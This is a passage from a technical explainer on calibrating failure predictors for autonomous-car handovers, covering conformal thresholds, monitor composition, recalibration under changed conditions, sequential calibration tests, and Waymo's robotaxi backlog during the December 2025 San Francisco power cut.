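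The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so even a useless predictor can satisfy it. When Luo and colleagues replaced the gripper's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the guaranteed bound, but the system raised an alarm in 90% to 95% of successful grasps. A random score can catch 95% of failures only by raising an alarm about 95% of the time.

Here is the comparison for the original log of 10,000 windows and 100 failures, using the earlier costs:

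| | Random score | Example predictor, threshold 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9,405 | 2,805 |
| Precision | 1% | 3.3% |
| Total cost | 15,500 | 8,900 |

Both systems miss 5% of failures, but the random one costs more than requesting a handover in every window, which costs 15,000. An engineer could apply the same ranking argument to safe windows to limit false alarms instead, but that would not limit misses. Podolinsky and colleagues set targets for both, and in some runs no threshold met both targets.

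Finally, the rule gives no probability of failure for the current window. Feldman and colleagues do calculate a conformal p-value between 0 and 1 for each state, and describe it as a calibrated measure of safety. A p-value of 50% means roughly that half of past errors looked less dangerous than this state does. Suppose 2% of safe windows also look at least this dangerous. If 1% of all windows fail, about 20% of the windows at or above this level of danger fail. If 0.1% of all windows fail, about 2.4% of them do. The p-value is the same in both cases, so it can't replace p in the break-even formula.

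### Confidence composition

Another kind of guarantee starts with a mathematical proof that the system is safe under stated assumptions. For example, an engineer might prove that a car stays in its lane if it starts near the centre and its sensors are accurate to within 20 cm. The proof is useful on the road only if the car can detect whether these assumptions hold.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose using a separate monitor to estimate the probability that each verification assumption holds. They calibrate each monitor with logistic scaling on log odds and then combine the outputs. This method still needs calibrated probabilities for the assumptions, though not for failure itself, so engineers can develop and test each monitor separately.

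If the proof requires two assumptions, the simplest way to combine the monitors' outputs is to multiply them. Outputs of 99.5% and 99.8% give a confidence of 99.3%, so the failure probability is at most 0.7% if the outputs are accurate and the assumptions are independent. If heavy rain tends to break both assumptions together, the correct limit could be as low as 0.5%. The true failure probability could be lower still, because the car may stay safe when an assumption fails.

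Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the expected calibration error (ECE) of the combined output. Let d₁ and d₂ be the maximum calibration errors of the two monitors, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of their outputs. For the product,

ECE ≤ max(4d₁d₂, s₁s₂ + d₁ + d₂ + d₁d₂).

For a weighted average with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1,

ECE ≤ max(d₁ + d₂ + d₁d₂, max(w₁, w₂) + d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂).

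Both limits require that the two assumptions be independent of each other once the combined output is known. They also require that the combined output add no information about a monitor's assumption beyond what that monitor's own output provides. The limit for the product further requires that knowing the combined output not make either monitor's output more variable.

If d₁ and d₂ are both 2 percentage points and the standard deviations are 10 points, the limit is about 5 points for the product and 54 points for an equally weighted average. The limit for the average is never below 50 points, because one weight is always at least half. An average is a poor match for a proof that needs both assumptions, because outputs of 100% and 0% average to 50% even though the proof certainly doesn't apply.

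Two more conditions connect the assumptions to safety: the system should rarely stay safe when it behaves in ways the mathematical model doesn't cover, and it should rarely stay safe when the assumptions fail. If the probability of staying safe is at most a in the first case and b in the second, the ECE for predicting safety is at most the ECE for predicting the assumptions plus a + b. These conditions keep the monitor from being too pessimistic. A limit on overconfidence doesn't need them, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold.

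That limit is still loose for rare failures. Ruchkin and colleagues show that if the product x is larger than both errors, d₁ and d₂, both assumptions hold with a probability of at least (x − d₁)(x − d₂). Even if both errors are zero, a product of 99.5% guarantees a probability of only 99.0%. The failure probability could then be 1%, twice the handover threshold of 0.5%. Squaring the product gives a more cautious estimate.

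They tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, an underpowered car had to build up enough speed to climb a hill within 110 steps. The hill was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. One monitor checked whether the starting position and sensor noise were within the range covered by the proof, and the other checked whether the car's recent motion matched the model. In the second, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds, and a fin jammed in about a third of runs. The data came from 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle.

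These are the results for predicting safety:

| Output | ECE, car (points) | ROC area, car | ECE, underwater (points) | ROC area, underwater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 28.5 | 0.70 | 11.1 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 24.1 | 0.67 | 23.9 | 0.66 |
| Product | 12.9 | 0.78 | 10.7 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 22.3 | 0.74 | 18.8 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression on both | 12.9 | 0.76 | 7.9 | 0.83 |

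The product improved both calibration and ranking, although only slightly for the underwater vehicle. Logistic regression did better for that vehicle, but it needs data from both monitors at the same moments. Combining the monitors didn't always improve calibration. For the underwater vehicle, the weighted average had a larger error than the first monitor alone, and for the car, a Bayesian combination had the largest error of all.

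The car stayed safe in 18% of runs where the assumptions failed, and the underwater vehicle in 6%. The theoretical limit on the product's error is therefore at least 27 percentage points for the car and 17 for the underwater vehicle, well above the errors in the table. But even an error of 10.7 points is too large for a handover threshold of 0.5%.

Ruchkin and colleagues also recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, the product no longer overestimated safety at any confidence level, but its ECE rose from 10.7 to 31 points. For the car, the largest overestimate stayed at about 18 points, because the second monitor remained overconfident at outputs above 90%.

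### Choosing between a miss rate and a probability

A fixed miss rate suits a regulator, who can check it by counting failures without agreeing on the cost of a handover. But the limit implies a cost anyway. In the log of 100,000 windows with 90 failures, the lowest-cost threshold misses 28% of failures. Here is what stricter limits would require:

| Requirement | Requests | Failures caught, on average |
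|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost (threshold 0.5%) | 2,000 | 65 |
| Miss at most 10% | 10,000 | 81 |
| Miss at most 5% | 55,000 | 85.5 |

Meeting the 10% limit takes 8,000 more requests and catches 16 more failures, which is 500 requests per extra failure caught. With the earlier costs, catching a failure is worth only 200 requests. The 5% limit is much harder to meet because the last nine failures are in the 90,000 safest windows, which the predictor can't rank. To catch half of those failures, it has to request a handover in half of those windows.

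A calibrated probability is better when the harm from a failure varies by scene, because the car can adjust its threshold. A fixed limit on misses counts a failure beside oncoming traffic the same as one in an empty car park. The probability also lets an engineer estimate the drawbacks of a proposed limit before adopting it, as in the table.

An engineer can combine the two methods by using the calibrated probability as the score for the conformal rule. Suppose the rule gives a threshold of 0.3%, while the cost-based thresholds are 0.125% beside oncoming traffic and 12.5% in the car park, as before. The car uses the lower threshold in each scene, which is 0.125% beside traffic and 0.3% in the car park. Every window that the conformal rule would flag still triggers a request, so the limit on misses holds, but the car park gets extra false alarms. A regulator could avoid these by applying the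 limit only to serious failures, and the engineer would then set the conformal threshold using only past serious failures.

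## Keeping probabilities trustworthy when conditions change

A car is most likely to leave its operating envelope in conditions that are rare in its training data, such as fresh snow. The failure predictor is usually trained on few examples of those conditions too, so its probabilities may be least accurate when a handover matters most. A good result on a calibration test before release doesn't rule this out, because the test drives come from the same roads, seasons and software as the rest of the data.

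### Three kinds of change

The right repair depends on what has changed:

| Change | Example | What stays the same | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | The first snow of winter | The risk in any given scene | Reweighting, if the old data include some snow |
| New base rate | A route with slippery asphalt that looks normal to the camera | What the windows before a failure look like | A shift in the log odds (the intercept) |
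| New relation between inputs and failure | A software update to the driving program | The scenes the car meets | New labels |

Reweighting weights each old window by how common its type is now relative to how common it was in the old data. Suppose 5,000 windows have a prediction of 1%. Six of the 100 windows in snow fail, as do 44 of the other 4,900. The overall failure rate is 1%, so the predictor appears calibrated. For a winter route where half the windows with this prediction are in snow, reweighting gives an estimated failure rate of about 3.4%. But most of that estimate comes from six failures, and if the old data contained no snow, no weighting could produce it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) adds that the theoretical limit on the error after reweighting depends on how much the new conditions differ from the old ones, which is unknown in practice.

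A new base rate is easier to correct for. If the slippery route triples the odds of failure in every scene, the base-rate formula adds ln 3 (about 1.1) to the log odds. A prediction of 0.2% becomes 0.6%, and the car now requests a handover. The correction would be wrong if the route were harder because of sharp bends that the camera can see. A calibrated predictor already gives higher probabilities on those bends, so shifting the log odds would count the extra risk twice.

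A software update can make the predicted probabilities wrong even if the scenes and the total number of failures stay the same. Suppose an update makes the car steadier in low sun, where the risk of failure falls from 2% to 0.2%, but slower to react to merging traffic, where the risk rises from 0.2% to 2%. The predictor now ranks these scenes in the wrong order. The engineer needs to collect outcomes from the updated program, perhaps by replaying old drives in simulation, and probably has to retrain the predictor.

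New inputs are visible in the camera images at once. The other two changes may show up only in the outcomes.

### Calibration in the dark and with faulty steering

Mao and colleagues (2025) found that image-by-image adaptation reduced misses on distorted images, but they didn't measure calibration. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured it using a small physical car driving around a 20-metre indoor track. A network predicted from one image whether the car would be close enough to its intended path up to 50 frames later. An overhead camera supplied the labels.

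They trained and recalibrated the network on normal driving, then tested it on 22,253 frames with one of four problems: darkness, blur, noise in the steering and throttle commands, or delayed and frozen images. These are the calibration errors, averaged over the horizons and the four problems:

| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.274 |
| Histogram binning | 0.254 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.233 |
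| Logistic scaling | 0.220 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.218 |
| Temperature based on similarity to known images | 0.184 |
| Mao and colleagues' method | 0.116 |

The four standard methods removed at most a fifth of the error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found even less benefit outside driving. Temperature scaling fitted to clear satellite images left the ECE on heavily clouded ones at about 0.40.

Mao and colleagues' own method raises the temperature for scenes with a higher autoencoder reconstruction error, the anomaly score that SelfOracle uses. A higher temperature moves the predicted probability towards 50%. They set the strength of this effect using artificial problems, such as fog and pixelation, that differed from the four in the test. The method also averages the predictions for each image and eight slightly altered copies. Averaging alone gave an ECE of 0.162, so the reconstruction error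 accounts for much of the improvement.

It is unclear whether this would work for rare failures. Between 29% and 57% of the test frames were unsafe, so moving a prediction towards 50% usually moved it towards the true rate. On a real road, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 would turn a failure probability of 0.1% into 1%. With a handover threshold of 0.5%, the car would then request a handover in a strange but harmless scene. Even in normal driving, the method had an ECE of 0.121, which is far too large for that threshold.

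The changed conditions also worsened the ranking. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.94 in normal driving to between 0.68 and 0.77, and in darkness at the longest horizon it was 0.55. A correction that uses only the output can't undo this loss.

Thresholds set for a target miss rate have the same problem. In ongoing work on a camera system that detects road users and other objects, Taylor and colleagues set a threshold to miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the system missed 28% to 36%. Separate night thresholds met the target but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. The car also has to select the right threshold for the conditions, and when the team tried to recognise the weather from camera images, they couldn't reliably identify fog.

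### Comparing expected and observed failures

A company can check calibration in service by adding up the predicted probabilities over a period and comparing the total with the number of failures. When a human takes over above the threshold, the company can't observe whether the system would have failed, so the simplest check uses only the windows without a handover request. The earlier log of 100,000 windows has 98,000 of these, with 25 expected failures.

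If the predictions are correct and failures are independent, the count roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 25, and about 95% of the time it will be between 16 and 35. If the next 278 hours of driving contain 40 failures, the predictor is probably underestimating the risk, because a count that high would occur only about 0.3% of the time under these assumptions. The true risk is likely between 1.1 and 2.2 times the predicted risk.

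The engineer should next find out where the extra failures occurred. If there were 10 in the 90,000 safest windows, where nine were expected, and 30 in the 8,000 windows with a prediction of 0.2%, the problem is in the second group. Its failure rate is now about 0.38%, which is still below the 0.5% handover threshold, so the car is making the right decisions, but with much less margin than before.

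Clustered failures make the check less certain. If they come in pairs, for instance because a car often fails twice on the same icy road, the 95% range widens to roughly 11 to 39 failures. Comparing whole days or drives accounts for the clustering.

Late labels can hide a calibration problem. If staff must review each suspected failure and have confirmed only 24 of 40 so far, the log nearly matches the 25 failures expected, even though the final count could be much higher. The engineer should include a window in the expected and observed totals only after its review period has ended, whether or not it contained a failure. Until then, a sudden change in the camera images or in the rate of handover requests can give an early warning, because detecting either change requires no labels.

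### Tests that allow repeated looking

An engineer who tests a predictor's calibration every week at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of getting at least one false warning in 52 weeks, even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated. This assumes the weekly tests are independent.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) develops tests that an engineer can check at any time, using a quantity called an e-value. It works like money in a series of fair bets against the predictor. The bettor starts with 1 and, before each outcome, chooses an alternative probability q to the predicted probability p. The money is then multiplied by q/p if the window fails and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. If p is correct, the average multiplier is

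p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1.

If the predictor is calibrated, the bettor can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the engineer checks it.

Suppose the bettor always sets q to 1.5p. Each failure multiplies the money by 1.5, and each safe window reduces it slightly. When the predicted probabilities add up to 25 expected failures, the bettor has about 0.09 if 25 failures occurred and 41 if 40 did. The engineer can reject the predictor in the second case because 41 is above 20. The evidence is weaker than in the single Poisson check, where the probability was 0.3%, because a test that allows the engineer to look at the results at any time needs more data. This bet would also miss an overestimate of the risk. To detect one, the engineer can put half of the money on a second series of bets with q below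 p and add the two totals.

Plotting the e-value over time helps show when the predictor was miscalibrated. According to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), the e-value rises while the predictor is miscalibrated in the way the bettor assumed.

The simple version requires each outcome to be known before the next bet. If the car makes a ten-second prediction every second, the outcomes of ten predictions are always unknown. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that multiplying such overlapping results is not valid. One remedy is to combine separate series and require more evidence. For ten steps, the scaling in *Assessing the calibration* raises the limit from 20 to about 125. Betting on only every tenth prediction avoids the higher limit but discards most of the data.

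### Updating the recalibration function

When a check finds an error, the engineer can refit the recalibration function, or let it adjust continuously. Online logistic scaling keeps the formula σ(a L(p) + b) and updates a and b as labels arrive:

1. Calculate the corrected probability for each window with the current a and b.
2. When the outcomes are known, subtract each corrected probability from its outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
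3. Add the sum of these differences, times a small step size, to b.
4. Multiply each difference by the window's original log odds L(p), and add the sum, times the step size, to a.
5. Use the new a and b for the next windows.

If failures are more common than predicted, b rises and so do the probabilities. The first updates can be erratic when there have been few failures. *Better Boosting with Bandits for Online Learning* (2020) reduces this by softening the labels. After three failures, for example, a failure counts as 0.8 instead of 1.

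With suitable step sizes, the average logarithmic score approaches that of the best fixed a and b chosen in hindsight. Even the best logistic curve may be miscalibrated, so *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) adds a second correction, calibeating, which uses the past outcomes of similar predictions to remove the remaining error.

These results hold over the long run, but errors can still be large just after a change. Suppose a software update triples the odds of failure, and each weekly recalibration halves the remaining error in log odds. The predicted odds are too low by a factor of 3 in the first week, 1.7 in the second and 1.3 in the third. Correcting the whole error at once would be faster, but with 25 failures a week, chance alone would then move the probabilities by up to about 40% in either direction.

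The updates also need outcomes from cases where the predicted failure probability was above the threshold. The system hands over control in those cases, so the company can't observe whether the system would have failed. The company has to get those outcomes from simulation or from test vehicles on which the predictor runs without triggering handovers.

### Adaptive conformal thresholds

The conformal rule from the previous section sets a threshold from the scores of past failures, and its limit on misses fails when new failures look different. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the threshold after each error. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies it to a robot's safety filter. For a handover system with a target miss rate of ε, it would work like this:

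1. Start with a working miss rate ε₁ = ε, and use it to set the threshold by the conformal rule.
2. When the next failure occurs, or would have occurred without a handover, set err to 1 if the system missed it and 0 if it requested a handover in time.
3. Calculate the next working rate, εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + λ(ε − err), where λ is the step size.
4. Set a new threshold and repeat.

With ε = 5% and λ = 0.01, each missed failure lowers the working rate by 0.95 percentage points, and each failure caught in time raises it by 0.05 points. Nineteen catches offset one miss, so the changes balance when 5% of failures are missed.

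The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these steps. After T failures, the number of misses minus εT equals (ε₁ − ε_{T+1})/λ. If the working rate falls to zero or below, the car requests a handover in every window and can't miss, so the working rate can't fall much further. In this example, the number of misses can never exceed 5% of failures by more than about six. The miss rate is therefore at most 11% after 100 failures and 5.6% after 1,000, whatever happens to the weather, the roads or the software.

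But all the extra misses can come in the same storm. With 99 recorded failures, the car starts requesting a handover in every window only after five misses in a row. It then continues until it has caught 15 failures, which takes about 46 hours at the failure rate in the earlier log. With λ = 0.05, a single miss has the same effect, but three catches end it. The larger step responds faster to a real change, but it also makes the car request handovers constantly after an ordinary miss of the kind a 5% target allows. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that steps that shrink over time let the threshold settle when conditions are stable. Shrinking steps would also slow the threshold's response to the next change.

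Late labels add to the lag. If ten failures occur before the first review is complete, the system uses the old threshold for all ten. The long-run guarantee can still hold, but *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows that the working rate can go further out of range as the longest delay grows. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the information is still useful when it arrives. For example, the roads may be dry by the time staff have reviewed the failures from a storm.

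The guarantee has two further weaknesses for handovers. If the company can't observe the failures that handovers prevented, it records only the misses, and the working rate falls until the car requests handovers constantly. The standard update also responds the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) criticises this and proposes an update that depends on severity.

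### Unfamiliar inputs as a second trigger

All of these updates require data on failures. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can instead request a handover at the first snowy image, even if the predicted failure probability is low.

The predictor's own confidence is a poor substitute for reconstruction error in detecting changed conditions. Mao and colleagues tested how well different scores separated the four changed conditions from normal driving. The predictor's confidence had an area under the ROC curve of 0.54, close to guessing, while reconstruction error had 0.83. Reconstruction error also responded to faulty steering and delayed images, because the car strayed from its usual path and the view changed. However, a car already off its path may have little time left for a handover.

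Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, use a second trigger in a simulated platoon. Automated cars follow a lead vehicle and read speed-limit signs, and each image is compared with the training data in three colour channels. If the difference is significant at the 1% level in any channel, the car ignores the sign classifier and switches to a simpler form of cruise control. With three tests per image, up to 3% of familiar images could set off the trigger by chance. At ten images a second, that would mean up to 18 false alarms a minute, so a real car would need a stricter significance level or a rule that the difference must persist across several images.

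Detectors of changed inputs may flag scenes that are unfamiliar but harmless. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) makes this point and cites work that instead predicts safety violations directly and keeps updating the predictor. In Mao and colleagues' recordings, 29% of the blurred frames were unsafe, compared with about 48% in normal driving. The difference may come from how they recorded the runs, but it shows that an unfamiliar image doesn't necessarily mean higher risk. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests a detector on driving data with snow, sleet and new cities, but scores it by how well it recognises the change, so a high score doesn't establish that the flagged scenes are dangerous.

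The break-even rule can settle whether the extra requests are worthwhile. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 windows are in fresh snow, and that the predictor gives them all a failure probability of 0.1%. A detector flags 800 of them, along with 500 familiar windows that would almost all have been safe:

| True failure rate in snow | Extra requests | Extra failures caught | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
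| 2% | 1,300 | 16 | 1,900 |
| 0.8% | 1,300 | 6.4 | −20 |
| 0.1% | 1,300 | 0.8 | −1,140 |

The detector is worth having if the risk in snow is above about 0.8%. Nobody knows that risk before the first winter, which is the best argument for the detector and also why it may produce many false alarms.

A milder response can make the decision easier. If slowing down is a tenth as bad as a handover and averts half of the failures, its threshold is 0.1/(0.5 × 250), or 0.08%. The car could slow down for any unfamiliar scene and request a handover only if the predicted risk also rises or the scene stays unfamiliar. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a response and a deadline for every condition a monitor checks, and lists excessive alerts as one way a monitor can fail. As the company collects outcomes in snow, it can recalibrate the predictor for those scenes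 and stop treating them as unfamiliar.

This kind of detector does not protect against a software update that changes how the car behaves in ordinary scenes. The images still look familiar, so the new risk shows up only in outcomes.

### The San Francisco power cut

An unusual event can affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

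Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes ordinary traffic delays as well as stops caused by dark signals. One car could stop several times, so the count is not a number of cars, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

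*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency warns that its staff probably undercounted the incidents, and that the cars' effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

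These were requests for advice, and the remote operator does not take over the vehicle (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo's accounts also don't connect the requests to a predicted failure probability, so the case is evidence about operator capacity, not calibration.

The same queue could form even if the predictor were perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example, five operators could handle 100 requests an hour from 200 cars. If a power cut raised requests to 300 an hour, 100 would be waiting after half an hour, and the next car would wait an hour for an answer. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue but leave more cars to cross risky junctions alone. A car that can't get a prompt answer needs a fallback that doesn't block the road, such as pulling over before the junction.

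Waymo has since added an alert that detects sudden increases in requests about dark signals without needing labelled failures. Waymo can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there have more context and make fewer requests. SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March 2026, the company declined to give its ratio of operators to cars, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge it could handle.
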